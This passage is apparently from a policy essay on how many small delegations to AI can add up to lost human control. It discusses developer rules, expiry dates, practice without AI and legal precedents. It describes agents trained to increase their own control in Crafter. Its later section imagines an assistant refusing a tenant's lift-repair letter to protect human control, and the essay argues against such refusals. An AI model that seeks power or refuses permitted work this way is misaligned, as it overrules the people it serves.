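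In all these methods, it matters a great deal whose power the system increases. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents maximise their own ability to control their surroundings. The agents learned to gather resources and survive, and in the game Crafter they built a house. This is impressive in a game, but few people would want their purchasing software to increase its own control.

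### What developers' published rules can reach

Developers already publish rules that go beyond the four requirements. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* says that giving AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power calls for extreme caution and should be avoided for now where possible. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, adding, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). The aim is for AI systems to act as the same check on power as the soldiers and officials they might replace.

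Since September 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has included a commitment by the company not to let its models undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. It tells models not to adopt goals of their own, including enforcing laws or morality. It also says that an agent working independently should have an agreed scope, with limits on side effects and a time or condition after which it must stop unless somebody approves a new scope.

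A model with access to only one conversation can apply some of these rules. If a minister asked it to draft a law giving an AI system permanent control of the electricity grid, the problem would be clear from the request. But the association's director never asks for anything irreversible. Her delegations become hard to reverse because an employee leaves and the board doesn't replace him, and neither event would necessarily come up in a conversation about valves.

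The constitution partly addresses this by asking Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose its response as a policy for all of them. If Claude knew how much each of a hundred associations would gain by closing a training post, and how much that would harm the others, it could work out that helping all of them would leave every one worse off. In practice, it would rarely know this. Claude also can't learn what this association delegated last year by imagining other users.

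Giving the model a memory of its work would help with the second problem, but would reduce privacy somewhat. Tomašev and colleagues also want AI agents to notice when a request is technically safe but doubtful enough in context to challenge or refer to a person. Their proposal draws on what management theorists call a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. The aim is sensible, but such agents could still miss requests like the twenty-third delegation, which didn't look doubtful to anybody.

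Published rules describe how a company intends its model to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announces such rules, acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always follow them. Even a model that followed its rules perfectly would still lack facts needed to judge accumulated effects. Those facts are mostly in payrolls, board minutes and other companies' plans, which people are better placed than a model to collect.

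### Expiry dates, practice and limits

Organisations and governments could apply a cumulative standard without any change to their AI systems. These are four ways of doing it:

| Rule | Who applies it | What it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegations lapse unless renewed | The board or legislature that made them | Small losses over time, if it reviews all delegations together | Attention, and disruption if one lapses |
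| Staff regularly do the work without AI | The organisation, with an outside check | Thresholds, before the organisation crosses them | Pay and slower work |
| A limit on AI's share of decisions | A regulator or the organisation itself | Small losses over time, and harm spread over many organisations if the limit covers them all | Useful delegations that it forbids |
| Public indicators of AI's role | A statistics office | Trends that no single organisation can see | Collecting the data |

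The timing of renewals makes a large difference. If each of the association's delegations comes up in a different month, the board will compare each one with the current arrangement, under which taking back a single function seems expensive and pointless, and it may well renew all hundred. If they all lapse on the same day every three years, the board has to consider the whole arrangement, and can ask what its staff could do in the first year that they can't do now.

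Renewal can become a formality. The British Parliament has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years and approve its continuation in the years between, a practice that began in 1689 out of distrust of standing armies. It always does so, because the armed forces would otherwise have no discipline code. But expiry dates do sometimes take effect. Section 215 of the American Patriot Act, a surveillance power that had been extended repeatedly, lapsed in March 2020 because Congress failed to renew it. The difference is partly that intelligence agencies could carry on without that power. An expiry date on the association's budgeting system is only credible if somebody else can produce a budget.

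For that reason, expiry dates need to be combined with practice at doing the work without the system. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because continuous use of automatic systems could weaken their skills. The association's staff could likewise schedule repairs themselves for one week a year. If having people do the work costs £30,000 a year more than using the system, one week adds about £600, plus the cost of keeping enough staff who know how to do it. If the week goes badly, the board learns while it can still recruit that it is close to a threshold.

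Limits on AI's share of decisions are easier to state than to apply. Suppose the association makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 940 are orders for parts and one is the budget. It could meet a 50 per cent limit by having a clerk sign 500 orders for valves while the system wrote the budget. To prevent this, a regulator would have to weight decisions by importance, and firms would dispute the weights. A narrower rule would give more protection with fewer restrictions. For example, it could bar the system that proposes a budget from also supplying the only figures for checking it.

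Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's role in corporate decisions, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as distinct from the shares of labour and capital. These would measure how far AI had spread but not whether people could still change course, because an economy could have a high AI share and capable supervisors, or a modest share and supervisors who approve everything.

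*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation doesn't amount to disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A statistics office could track these conditions by asking a sample of organisations how often they overruled their AI systems, how many weeks they would need to replace them, and when they last took back a delegated task. The answers would be rough, and a low rate of overruling could just mean that the systems were good. Tests in which staff run a service without AI would be more reliable but would cost more.

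### How the law judges a series of acts

Legislators and courts have dealt with accumulated effects before. For decades, regulations under the US National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider how a project's effects added to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. The definition of cumulative impact included "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". An agency reviewing a tenth small dam on a river therefore had to consider the other nine. As written, the regulations covered both losses that build up slowly and harm by many separate actors.

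The rule has since lost much of its force. The White House council responsible for the regulations dropped the definition in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew all its regulations in 2025, leaving agencies to follow their own procedures. In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far a review should extend. It held that the agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah didn't have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects.

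One reason for the retreat was that a full environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Even after a review, agencies can still approve a project that causes harm, because the Act requires them only to study it. A similar review would be absurd for every office that automates its letters, but it might be justified when a government plans to automate all of its tax collection.

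Merger policy offers a less demanding model. US authorities measure market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. Under guidelines issued in 2023, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this figure by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. Suppose a company with 10 per cent of a market already above 1,800 buys seven rivals with 2 per cent each, one at a time. Each purchase raises the figure by less than 100 points (40, 48, 56, 64, 72, 80 and 88), but together they raise it by 448.

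The same guidelines therefore let the authorities examine the whole series when a merger is part of one. The Federal Trade Commission had taken a similar approach in September 2023, when it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners over a long series of purchases of doctors' practices in Texas. This approach works well for one company with a history of deals, and it would suit the housing association, whose own minutes list all hundred delegations. It would do less about a hundred associations that each delegated once, since none of them has a series to examine.

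A rule that did cover all hundred would raise a fairness problem. If the region could safely lose forty training posts, the first forty associations to close theirs would save money and the forty-first would have to keep paying, although its post was no more valuable than the others. Associations might hurry to delegate before the limit took effect. A regulator could make those that closed their posts pay those that kept them, which would share the cost more fairly and remove much of the reason to hurry.

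The law on delegation is a third source. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI systems to US government agencies, which know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance, it must say so very clearly. Agencies must give their real reasons, consider the evidence and invite public comment. Judges can check all this even when they can't tell whether the decision was right. Caputo suggests similar rules for AI, but would leave some decisions, such as the thresholds for critical risks, to people or to AI under close human direction.

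A compliant system could easily meet the requirement to give real reasons, because its reasons would be honest. But courts applying these doctrines mostly examine one delegation at a time. Congress could hand over a hundred minor subjects in a hundred statutes, each with an intelligible principle and none raising a major question. And the Supreme Court has used the intelligible-principle test to strike down grants of power to the executive only twice, both times in 1935. So administrative law offers good ways to supervise a delegation, but does little to limit how many there can be.

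### Refusing people for the sake of their control

The most obvious objection to a cumulative standard is that it could lead AI systems to override people in the name of protecting human control. Suppose a tenant asks her assistant for a letter about a broken lift, and it declines because too many tenants now rely on AI to write. The refusal reduces her small influence over her landlord far more than the letter would have. If the same model refuses millions of people for the same reason, its developer has overruled all of them based on its own view of social trends. An article in Lawfare questions where a document that sets such standards for AI systems gets its authority, and nobody elected the people who write it.

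This objection seems decisive against refusal as a general policy, but it is much weaker against telling people what is happening. For example, the association's system could point out in its monthly reports that staff were signing far fewer orders than at the start. The director would remain free to ignore this. A duty to point out such changes would go further than honesty requires, but it would break none of the four requirements. People would soon stop noticing such remarks if they appeared under every answer, so it would be better to save them for renewals and large changes.

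The objection is also weaker when people choose the rule themselves. A board might instruct its system to stop placing unsigned orders once staff sign fewer than a quarter of all orders. When the system stops and asks for a signature, it is following the board's instructions. The director may find this irritating, but the board can repeal the rule at its next meeting. A similar defence applies to a law that a parliament has passed and can repeal, although the law also binds people who voted against it.

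In a difficult intermediate case, the board tells the system to stop mentioning signatures, and a compliant system has to stop. An outside auditor could still mention them, which is one reason not to rely entirely on the system whose role is growing.

### Rules that cover only some firms

A rule that binds some firms or countries may also just move the activity elsewhere. If a regulator blocks 60 delegations and 45 similar ones take place instead at firms outside its reach, the total falls by only 15. The regulated firms may also lose customers, for the competitive reasons already described, and then ask for the rule's repeal.

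How much the 45 other delegations matter depends on the harm. An association that keeps its own staff in practice can take its work back whatever the neighbouring associations do. But keeping enough repair workers in the region, or enough taxpayers whom the government needs, depends heavily on the other delegations, so a rule against these shared losses has to cover most of the people who cause them.

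Governments can sometimes regulate a service based on where people use it rather than where the firm is based. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to some foreign companies if people in the Union use their systems' output. This stops a firm from escaping the rule by moving its office, but it doesn't help exporters who compete in countries without the rule.

Many public services, such as tax offices and council planning departments, face no such competition. Governments could introduce common expiry dates and regular practice there before asking private firms to do the same. Taxpayers would pay for this, and they could vote to end the rule if they thought the cost too high.
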